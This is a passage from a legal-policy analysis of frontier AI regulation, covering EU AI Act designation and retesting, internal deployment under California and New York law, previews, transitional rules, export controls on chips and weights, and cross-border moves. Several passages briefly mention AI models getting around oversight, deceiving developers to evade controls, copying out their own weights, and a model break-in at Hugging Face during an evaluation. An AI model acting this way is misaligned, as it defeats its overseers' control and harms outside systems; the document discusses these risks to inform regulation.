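A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also match the most advanced models. In principle, it then carries systemic risk under Article 51(1), and its provider must meet the heavier duties at once. But the provider does not have to notify, because under the guidelines only the compute threshold, or a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities, triggers notification. The Act also leaves the methods for measuring such capabilities to later delegated acts. In effect, the capability threshold has no set test and no date for running one.

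The Commission can fill the gap by designating the model if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the tools the model can use and the number of businesses that use it, so designation can cover a model that has improved without further training.

The duties that come with designation start when the Commission informs the provider, even if the model became much more capable a year earlier. They apply retroactively only if the model's training compute passed 10^25 FLOPs and the provider failed to notify the Commission. A designated provider can request reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later.

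The guidelines date from two weeks before these provisions took effect, so they contain no precedent for using the power. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so that list is the first place to check whether the Commission has designated any.

### Whether to keep retesting

Developers object that constant retesting would be expensive and often inconclusive, and both complaints have some support. OpenAI's more thorough assessments can include laboratory studies and reviews by outside experts, which no company could repeat after every small update. Continuous monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the models it monitors, though that figure is for monitoring models in use, not testing them.

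In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

The cost of testing is easier to limit than the uncertainty. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a set score that indicates a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and reserves expensive studies for cases that need them. The EU Code allows a similar division. A statute could require frequent automated tests, and a full assessment only when one of their results raises concern.

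A safety buffer allows for improvement between tests. Anthropic's early policy aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that it would have warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. If a developer with that buffer tests again after every fourfold increase in compute, the buffer has shrunk to 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, just before each new test. If letting the model make ten attempts is worth five times the training compute, as in the older estimate, that alone would more than use up what remains. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. The buffer is therefore more reliable if the developer tests with tools and repeated attempts from the start, and keeps the buffer for unforeseen improvements.

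Fixed testing intervals are easy to check, but capabilities can advance a lot between tests. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and classified Astra as Critical in September. Tests every six months would have fallen only once between the two. Developers also know the test dates in advance, so they can add tools or training just after one.

The law can avoid that problem by defining which material changes trigger a new test. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may fine-tune internal systems continuously and connect them to other systems, so a definition based on new versions would miss many changes. A better definition would list new tools, access to fine-tuning, publication of the weights, and more compute per request than the developer used in the last test. The developer would retest at the next fixed date or listed change, whichever came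 first.

To deal with inconclusive tests, a statute could apply its duties unless a current test rules the capability out. Companies have already taken a similar approach. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, and Anthropic, faced with similar doubts, committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Under such a statute, some harmless models would face extra duties for a while, but a developer would gain nothing from an early or inconclusive test. A badly designed test can still give false reassurance, so the statute would also have to require developers to test without refusals, with the tools users will have, and with at least as much compute per request as they plan to allow.

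## Internal use, previews and release dates

Many duties begin when a developer releases a model, including California's transparency report and the full risk assessment under the EU's Code of Practice. But a developer can use a model in-house for a year before selling it, or give it to selected customers and call that a preview. The duties start earlier if either of these counts as release.

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how laws treat internal deployment, the use of a working model inside the organisation that developed it. The scope of the rules is often unclear. The rules assess systems at fixed points, although an internal system can change daily. Regulators also lack information, because internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release. They found all three gaps, to varying degrees, in the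 EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA). For New York, they analysed a proposed amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Four definitions of release

The table compares the European Commission's guidelines, the enacted text of California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Kwon and Casper's account of the federal bill.

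| Instrument | What counts as release | Duties for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | The usual duties, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights |
| California SB 53 | Making a frontier model available to a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | Large developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
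| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration |
| Federal AIREA bill | Release or access outside the developer's custody | Developers must hand over materials on request |

The California and New York laws don't define "third party". Both define affiliates, but they use the term only to add up revenue. A laboratory that gives its model to 50,000 employees of its parent and sister companies could argue that these companies aren't third parties and that it therefore hasn't deployed the model. The opposite reading is just as natural, since each company is a separate legal person. Drafters should settle the point, because a large corporate group may have more users than many public products.

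The federal bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they had released anything. This would be hard to enforce because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the department can only ask companies it knows about, and in-house use gives it no reason to ask. The bill also prohibits non-compliant deployment, but that prohibition has no effect on a system that never leaves the developer's custody.

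### Internal use under the EU's Act

Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's guidelines lists examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary releases, such as offering a model for download or through a chatbot. The last covers a model a company uses only in its own internal processes, if those processes are essential to what it supplies to others or affect people's rights in the EU.

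In that example, the process has to be essential, but the model does not. Writing code is clearly essential for a software company, so a model that writes much of the code seems to qualify even if staff could do the work without it. Leading developers may already use models this way. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that only designs experiments for its successor is harder to classify, because no customer depends on those experiments yet.

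Kwon and Casper argue for wider coverage on different grounds. Under the Act, a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use. Recital 97 treats a provider's model as on the market once the provider builds it into such a system. Since an in-house model usually needs tools and connections to be useful, they conclude that the Act covers most working internal models.

That conclusion goes too far for ordinary models, because the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is stronger for models with systemic risk, which under the recital should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Even then, the articles of the Act define a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack.

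### The research exclusion

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Read literally, the exclusion covers almost every unreleased model. Yet a provider may have to notify the Commission of a general-purpose model with systemic risk before training begins, and a model outside the definition can't be one.

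The two provisions are consistent only if the exclusion doesn't protect a model that its developer intends to market. The Commission appears to read them this way. In paragraph 115, it expected companies to notify it if they were training or planning to train such a model "with a view to placing the model on the market".

The developer's intention then determines when the duty starts. Suppose two companies, Elm and Fir, each train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over six months, use it in-house for a year and release it on the same day.

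- Elm always meant to sell its model, so it notifies the Commission before training, about 18 months before release.
- Fir planned only in-house research and decides to sell a month before release. It notifies the Commission then.

For most of that time, the Commission knows about only one of two identical models. Fir may have changed its mind in good faith, but a company that already sells models will rarely train a larger one for purely scientific reasons. Recital 97 also limits the exclusion to models used solely for research, development and prototyping, so it ends once Fir's staff rely on the model for other work. The Commission could presume that any developer already selling models intends to market the next one, unless the developer shows otherwise.

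Even with notification, the Commission would learn little about how a company uses its model. Kwon and Casper note that signatories of the Code must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Until then, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

### Internal use in California and New York

Both states require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively".

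In practice, each developer can define the word in its own framework. This is better than having no limit, because the law then binds the developer to its definition. But a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to the framework. It could set the limit at 500 staff, later raise it to 5,000, give 3,000 people access the next day and publish the change four weeks later. If it gave them access before raising the limit, it would break its framework. Requiring developers to publish any relaxation before it takes effect would close this gap.

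The schedule for reports on internal use can also vary, though Kwon and Casper describe it as quarterly in both states. In California, a developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to any other schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

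Both laws require a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment during the period arguably has nothing to send, and the developer's own framework largely determines how often it assesses risk. If it assesses a model in January and lets the model launch training runs in February, the summary it sends in April may describe only the January version.

New York does more to identify the companies it should oversee. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, so the duty doesn't depend on release. The state has opened a registration portal, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but the Act doesn't require it to list internal models. The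 developer must renew the statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, so the state may at least learn of a sale.

Kwon and Casper found no independent check on what developers report in either state, but that has begun to change. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York review companies' frameworks. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits. An audit of compliance with a framework can show whether a company followed its own definition of extensive use, but the definition may still be a poor one.

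Developers have a legitimate objection to wider reporting, since an account of internal systems can reveal trade secrets. Both states respond by exempting these reports from public records law. However, New York's exemption mistakenly refers to assessments under section 1421, when the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The error probably comes from copying California's law, which has the framework and the summaries in one section. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a developer shouldn't have to depend on that.

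### When internal use should start to count

Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to replace vague words such as "extensively". A law could apply based on what a system does, such as whether the organisation relies on its work or whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. Or it could set a threshold for the total computation used to run the model in-house. They recognise that regulators would struggle to verify whether a system meets the first test, and that the second may track risk poorly.

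A computation limit could take months to apply, even to a model in heavy use. By the usual estimate, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If the duty began at 10^24 operations, the model could produce 5 trillion tokens first. Ten thousand agents, each producing 50 tokens a second, would take about 116 days to reach the limit, counting only the text they produce. A lower limit would apply sooner, but one agent with access to a critical system could do serious damage on its first day.

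A test based on access avoids that delay. The developer would have to complete an assessment before letting a model change production code, launch training runs or connect to outside systems. Somebody has to decide to grant such access and can record the decision, whereas "extensive" use may begin without anyone deciding to start it. The computation limit could remain as a backstop for models that staff use heavily without granting them any of this access.

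### Harm before release

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, showed that a model can harm outsiders without being released. The following month, OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra, which suggests that it also saw risk in internal use.

Both states ask whether a reported incident involved internal use, but they define critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of the incidents they cover must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in with smaller consequences probably counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could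 therefore go unreported if the agents did not deceive OpenAI in this way.

The EU's approach is broader. The European Commission treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including a model copying out its own weights, as serious incidents. Kwon and Casper add that signatories of the Code must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. The wording on breaches may not cover a model attacking someone else's systems, since the guidelines refer to breaches related to the model "or its physical infrastructure". A drafter could remove the doubt by making a model's unauthorised access to any outside system reportable, whatever the damage.

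### "Experimental" releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within days, anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app. Google didn't publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations, until about three weeks after the launch.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that the card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to gather feedback before a full launch and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already done safety testing and red-teaming. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including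 by outside testers.

Critics complained that the public could use the model before seeing the test results, but Google's answer addresses only whether it tested the model. The label doesn't change how many people were exposed to the model. However, the dispute concerned voluntary promises, and the card appeared before general availability.

Under California's law, which took effect nine months later, the word "experimental" has no legal effect of its own. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it makes a frontier model available to third parties. A report published three weeks after a launch like Google's would be late if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

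A developer could still try to use the exclusion for models supplied primarily for development or evaluation, which closely resembles Doshi's explanation. The argument is weak for an app open to everyone, because most people use it to get something done. It is stronger for a six-month preview with 30 companies that agree to report errors, even if thousands of their employees use the model for daily work. The law doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's matters. If the developer's purpose is enough, the developer can run the preview without publishing the report until general release.

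A narrower exclusion would cover people whom the developer engages to test the model, but not customers who use the results in their own business. The EU does not need this change, because the Act has no separate category for previews. A company that supplies a preview in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, has placed the model on the market.

### Models on the market before August 2025

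A developer facing a new duty usually wants a preview not to count as release. Under a transitional rule, which gives products already on the market more time to comply, it wants the preview to count. For general-purpose models in the EU, the cut-off was 2 August 2025. A preview the day before gave its provider until 2 August 2027 to comply, whereas a provider that first released its model on the cut-off date had to comply at once. In practice, the advantage is closer to one year, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone before August 2026.

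Suppose a company used a model to run its customer service in the Union in July 2025 and first sold the model in 2026. Paragraph 53 of the Commission's guidelines treats this internal use as placing the model on the market in 2025, so the company can claim the extra time. To claim it, the company must admit that it has been a provider since then, but that is a small disadvantage if it doesn't have to meet the duties until 2027.

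The extension is most valuable to a provider that keeps developing an old model. Suppose a provider released a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2025 and has since added 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so that 70 per cent of the training is new. The European Commission still treats it as the same model, and paragraph 109 of its guidelines applies the extension to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so the provider keeps the extra time.

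The guidelines set one limit. A lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, so a provider that starts again from scratch has a new model and gets no extension. But if it begins the new run from the old model's weights, it can argue that this is later development of the old model. It could use paragraph 23 to argue the same for a smaller model distilled from the old one.

By contrast, an unrelated company that added the same 7 × 10^25 FLOP to the same weights would far exceed the one-third threshold for modifiers and become the provider of a modified model. Because that model would be first released after August 2025, the company would owe the duties immediately.

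The Court of Justice could reject the Commission's reading and hold that a model with 70% new training is not the one that was on the market in 2025. The reasons for the extension support a narrower reading. The Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain old models or recover information that is no longer available. Those difficulties don't arise for new training, because by August 2025 providers knew the rules and could keep records of it.

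The Commission's reading is simple because it gives each model a single deadline, and the extension expires in August 2027 whatever the provider does. A court may also hesitate to penalise a provider for relying on published guidance. But the Commission could apply the duties to new training immediately and keep the extension for the rest. It already requires a downstream modifier to document only the modification, so it has a method for separating new work from old.

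### Transitional clauses in the 2026 Omnibus

The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets providers continue supplying a high-risk system, such as one used in recruitment, without meeting the new rules if the system was on the market or in service before those rules apply. The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly after that date.

According to Recital 39, once a provider has lawfully supplied a single unit before the deadline, it can go on selling others of the same type and model with no further certification. The rules for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027. A provider could redesign its system that November, supply one copy on 1 December and sell the same design for years. If it redesigned the system on 3 December instead, the full rules would apply.

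A rule based on the first unit makes some sense for machinery, because producing one machine shows that the design and production line exist. But an extra copy of software costs almost nothing, so a single early sale proves very little. The provider may not even need a customer, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. Internal use often leaves a model outside the rules on release, but here it could protect years of later sales.

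The Omnibus also gives providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video more time to meet the Act's marking requirement. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers have until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026.

| What was on the market or in service | Cut-off date | Does a later change end the extra time? | When does it end anyway? |
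|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No, on the Commission's reading, if the same provider develops the model | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Yes, if the design changes significantly | No end date, except for systems intended for public authorities |
| Systems that generate synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | No such condition | 2 December 2026 |

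A fixed end date limits the benefit of releasing a system early, and a condition on later changes stops a provider from relying on an old release date for what is really a new product. Only high-risk systems intended for public authorities are subject to both, because their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Systems for private buyers have no equivalent deadline, so a company could still be screening job applicants in 2035 with a system that has never had to meet the rules.

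## Moving data, weights and companies across borders

Export controls are the main example of rules that apply when something crosses a border, whether or not anyone has released a model. They require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad or to certain foreign recipients. To train a model, a developer must bring chips, data and engineers together, and it may later want the weights somewhere else. If a rule controls only the movement of chips, the developer can leave the chips where they are and move everything else.

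### Hard drives to Malaysia

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase (Huang and Lin, 2025, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, Wall Street Journal). Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data there, planning to build a model and take it home. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters.

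Accounts of the case disagree about how much data the drives held. Huang and Lin's original report gives 80 terabytes for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives 4.8 petabytes because it treats 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive. The original figure is the one to use, and it is also more plausible, because no hard drive on sale in 2025 held close to 80 terabytes.

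The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. The finished weights are much easier to move, since a connection that needs 75 days to send 80 terabytes of data can send 400 gigabytes of weights in about nine hours. Customs officers might find a suitcase of drives carrying training data out of the country, but they have little chance of stopping the trained model from coming back.

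The article does not establish that anyone broke US law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States widened its chip controls in October 2023. A supplier then needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to anywhere else on behalf of a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. The seller would therefore have needed a licence if the developer's own subsidiary had bought the servers, but the developer rented them and the chips stayed with the data centre. No US rule that companies then had to follow prohibited taking training data into Malaysia or the resulting weights into China.

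The legal risk depended on what the parties knew and told one another. The developer had first worked through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, and the developer registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Registering a local company is lawful, but lying to a chip supplier about who will use the chips may not be. The article doesn't report that anyone lied. Huang and Lin call the legal position opaque because several intermediaries usually stand between the Chinese user and the American manufacturer.

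They contrast this with a case of alleged deliberate evasion in Singapore, where the authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars. Malaysia's government was still verifying the reports about its data centres a week after the article appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Why a chip control doesn't cover the customer

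A licence to export a chip covers the chip, its destination and its recipient. When a data centre rents out computing time, the chip stays in place and keeps the same owner, while the customer sends data in and takes results out. If a foreign company trains a model this way, the weights are a new item, made abroad from the company's own data. The chip's licence doesn't cover them, though another rule might.

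The customer can also change after the chip arrives. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing technology firm that took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia, which the data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. An exporter that asked about the intended customer before shipping the servers could have been told, truthfully, that it was the American company. If the Beijing firm had signed its lease first, a truthful answer would have named that firm instead.

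In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to stop customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models. The guidance explained when existing law might already require a licence, mainly where a supplier knows that a model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not prohibit renting servers to Chinese companies in general. A test based on the supplier's knowledge also depends on timing, because a supplier can't know about a customer who hasn't appeared yet.

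An export rule could target the actual user more closely by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit the drafter set would determine whether the rule covered a customer with 300 servers. The drafter would also have to decide how to treat chips already installed and data centres that took on Chinese customers later.

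Congress has considered a more direct control, the Remote Access Security Act, which would prohibit foreign entities from using controlled items through a cloud network or similar system without a licence (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it as waiting in the Senate's banking committee.

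The bill's wording may not fit the Malaysian case. The official summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item "through a network connection". The engineers travelled to the building housing the servers, so their employer could argue that their access wasn't remote. The argument may fail, since people in a data centre normally reach its servers over a local network. A drafter could avoid the dispute by regulating use on behalf of a foreign company, wherever its staff are.

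The main objection to all these controls is that customers will turn to other suppliers. Nvidia told Huang and Lin that running the world's cloud services on American infrastructure, instead of foreign competitors' equipment, promotes national and economic security. The objection is stronger against a ban on renting than against a ban on selling, because a data centre that rents out chips can cut off a customer, whereas a seller loses that control once it has shipped the hardware.

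### The control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control model weights themselves. It has no force now, but it is still a useful guide for drafting because its drafters had to deal with publication, further training and training abroad in one text.

The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) to any other country if training it had taken 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose that figure because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. The count included fine-tuning but not collecting and curating training data, so it is unclear whether generating synthetic data counted.

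Companies based in the United States or in eighteen favoured foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could often receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for most other recipients. The rule did not restrict foreign customers' use of a model through an online service, because those customers never receive the weights.

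A control on exports from the United States would have missed models trained elsewhere. The rule therefore extended an existing part of US export law, the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain foreign goods made with American technology. In effect, it treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre or a major component of it was equipment on a list of controlled chips and computers, the weights came under US law wherever they went.

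The extension also covered changes after the main training run. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the operative text, includes a note that keeps foreign-made weights above the threshold covered after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. The bureau explained that the weights would remain covered even if the later training used uncontrolled equipment.

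But the note applies only to weights already above the threshold. Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations on controlled chips and then adds 2 × 10^25 on domestic chips outside the list. The weights leave the controlled data centre below the threshold, and uncontrolled equipment produces the final version. If the developer reverses the order, the controlled chips produce a model above the threshold, and the rule applies.

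The bureau could answer that controlled chips "produced" both models because they did most of the training for each, but the text doesn't specify how much is enough. The drafters may have overlooked the case because they assumed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, nearly all of which depended on US technology. That assumption matters less when a developer needs other chips only for the last fifth of the training.

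The rule also imposed some duties before any transfer. It warned cloud companies to ask certain foreign-owned customers training a model above the threshold whether they intended to export it. The bureau describes the warning as concerning American subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the operative text that AGORA reproduces covers any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the favoured destinations. Data centres with a special authorisation to receive chips had to promise not to train a model above the threshold, "in whole or in part", for a customer based outside those destinations. That phrase is useful to drafters because it covers a data centre that performs only one stage of training.

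Even so, the rule's provisions on models would probably not have affected the Malaysian project. If each of the 300 servers held eight chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 9.6 × 10^17 operations a second in total. They would need about four months to reach 10^25 operations and more than three years to reach 10^26. The rule's limits on chips were more relevant. It would have capped how many Malaysia could receive, and Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that buyers would have had to accept conditions on how they used the chips.

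The bureau told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). That was two days before companies had to comply, so no court or enforcement case shows how these provisions would have worked.

### Publishing before exporting

The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights completely. It also exempted closed models built on published weights, if the additional training stayed within a limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives that limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, whichever is higher. National Law Review gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10^25, but the bureau's own explanation is the better authority.

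The table shows how the rule would have applied to models each trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, assuming that no licence exception is available and that the most advanced published model is not ahead of them.

| Order of steps | Licence to export the final weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train in the United States with 1.1 × 10^26; keep the weights closed | Yes | The ordinary case |
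| Train with 1.1 × 10^26; publish | No | Published weights are exempt |
| Train with 9 × 10^25; publish; add 2 × 10^25 and keep the new weights closed | No | The extra training is within the allowance |
| Train with 9 × 10^25; send the weights abroad; add 2 × 10^25 there on controlled chips | Yes | The rule covers weights from controlled chips abroad |
| Train abroad with 9 × 10^25 on controlled chips; add 2 × 10^25 on other chips | Probably not | The weights pass the threshold only on uncontrolled chips |

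A developer that publishes an intermediate version of a model can export the improved closed version without the licence it would have needed if it had published nothing. Publishing gives competitors most of the model, so few companies would do it just to avoid a licence. But a company that publishes for business reasons would also get the exemption for its closed version.

A company could also stop needing a licence because someone else published a model. The rule exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a reference figure, which was set by the best published model. A company with a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations might have needed a licence to export it one day, but not the next, if a newly published model raised the figure to 2 × 10^26. The bureau reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download. *The Open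 Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, objects that this works as a ratchet, because each better open model exempts more closed ones. Since nobody can recall published weights, the exemption would remain even if the open model proved dangerous.

The bureau's reasoning is sound for a closed model that really is weaker than the published one, but the wording doesn't guarantee that, because the comparison is based on training operations rather than abilities. A developer with better algorithms could use fewer operations to train a stronger model than the published one and still qualify.

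### Reasons for exempting published weights

The bureau considered it futile to license a file that anyone can download, and it also gave reasons for allowing developers to publish model weights. Publication lets small research groups study a model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies can build products that large developers would not, and the bureau says many leading translation applications came from such companies. Governments and independent researchers can examine the risks for themselves.

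A July 2024 report by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, adds that open weights spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) makes a similar argument about competition and claims that open models can extend American technological leadership.

In 2026, Anthropic argued that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, whatever country they come from. It also suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security service. An exemption for publication would not apply to such a model, because its owner does not intend to publish it.

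In January 2025, the bureau judged that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open model above 10^26 operations and considered open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Both points concerned the market at the time, so a legislature that copies the exemption should check whether they still hold.

The reasons for letting people publish weights do less to justify the extra training allowed for closed models built on them. The bureau wanted users to be able to adapt open models without a licence, and it described this allowance as relatively small. But the allowance is 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the total training compute at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A research group or small company would need only a tiny fraction of that to adapt a model. A much lower allowance would have protected them and left less room for a large developer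 to publish early and keep the stronger version closed.

### Models first supplied outside the Union

The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. A developer might therefore supply only customers outside the EU and let one of them sell a product in the EU.

Suppose a Canadian laboratory supplies a model to a Japanese software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. Under paragraphs 57 to 59 of its guidelines, the European Commission treats the laboratory as having placed the model on the Union market, and therefore as its provider, unless the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the Union, including use in systems meant for the Union market. If it has done so and the Japanese company sells the program in Spain anyway, the Japanese company becomes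 the provider of the model.

The rule ensures that one of the two companies always owes the duties, which the guidelines do not ensure for a chain of modifiers who each stay below the one-third figure. But the Japanese company may be unable to perform those duties, because it did not train the model and may not know what data or how much computation the laboratory used. If the model has systemic risk, the Japanese company would also have to assess and reduce that risk, even though another company built the model. The rule therefore gives the Japanese company a strong reason to read its licence before it starts selling.

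The exclusion has to be genuine and made early. A licence that excludes the Union but gives the laboratory a share of Spanish sales would hardly be unequivocal. The laboratory also should not escape its duties by adding an exclusion after the program has gone on sale in Spain, because the model is already on the market by then. The Commission could remove any doubt by stating that an exclusion has no effect on products already on sale.

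### Training abroad and importing the model

UK copyright law regulates particular acts, such as copying and importing, and a developer can carry out some of them abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a picture agency sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion over the use of its photographs in training. The law covers copying in the UK, but there was no evidence that the training took place there. Getty dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025.

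It continued with a claim about the finished model. Under UK law, a person may not import an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This prevents someone from printing pirated books abroad and importing them.

The High Court ruled in November 2025 that an article could be intangible, so model weights could in principle qualify. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so anyone relying on this point should check whether the Court of Appeal has ruled.

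If Stability had trained the model in the UK, Getty could have pursued a claim over the copying involved in training, whatever the final weights contained. When a developer trains abroad and then imports the model, UK copyright law doesn't cover the copying. The import is also lawful, because the import rule applies only to copies and the model isn't one, even though it was made by copying. Patent law has faced related disputes over assembly and copying abroad.

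A legislature that wants to cover imported models has two established techniques. It can regulate what a process produces, as the Diffusion Rule did for weights produced with controlled chips, or it can make a duty depend on market entry, as the EU does. Under the AI Act, a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Recital 106 applies that duty wherever the model was trained. The EU duty covers more models than the British rule, but it gives less to someone in Getty's position because it requires a policy rather than providing a claim for damages.

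### Manus and a change of headquarters

A company can also move across borders. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, had Chinese founders and staff in China, but it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology exports and overseas investment.

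If the start-up had still been in China when it agreed to the sale, it would have been obvious that its technology was going to an American buyer, and the authorities could have reviewed the transfer in advance. After the move, the seller was based in Singapore. Any technology that left China may have left months earlier, when staff and code moved within the same business and no American buyer was involved to attract attention.

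Chinese law can cover a company that relocates before it is sold. Its regulations on technology exports apply to transfers out of the country through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so the relocation could itself count as an export. A licence would then depend on what technology left China and when, not on who bought the company afterwards. Enforcement is harder, because a regulator may not hear about an internal move until a sale makes it public. The regulator can still try to stop or reverse the sale, but this wouldn't remove the knowledge engineers already have. Readers can check for the outcome of this case in announcements from the ministry and from the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles security reviews of foreign investment.

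Regulators could learn of such moves sooner if developers had to give notice before relocating their headquarters or the team that builds their models. The duty would be too burdensome unless it excluded ordinary hiring and travel. It would also have to define relocation by where people work and who controls the code, since a company can change its registered address in a day.

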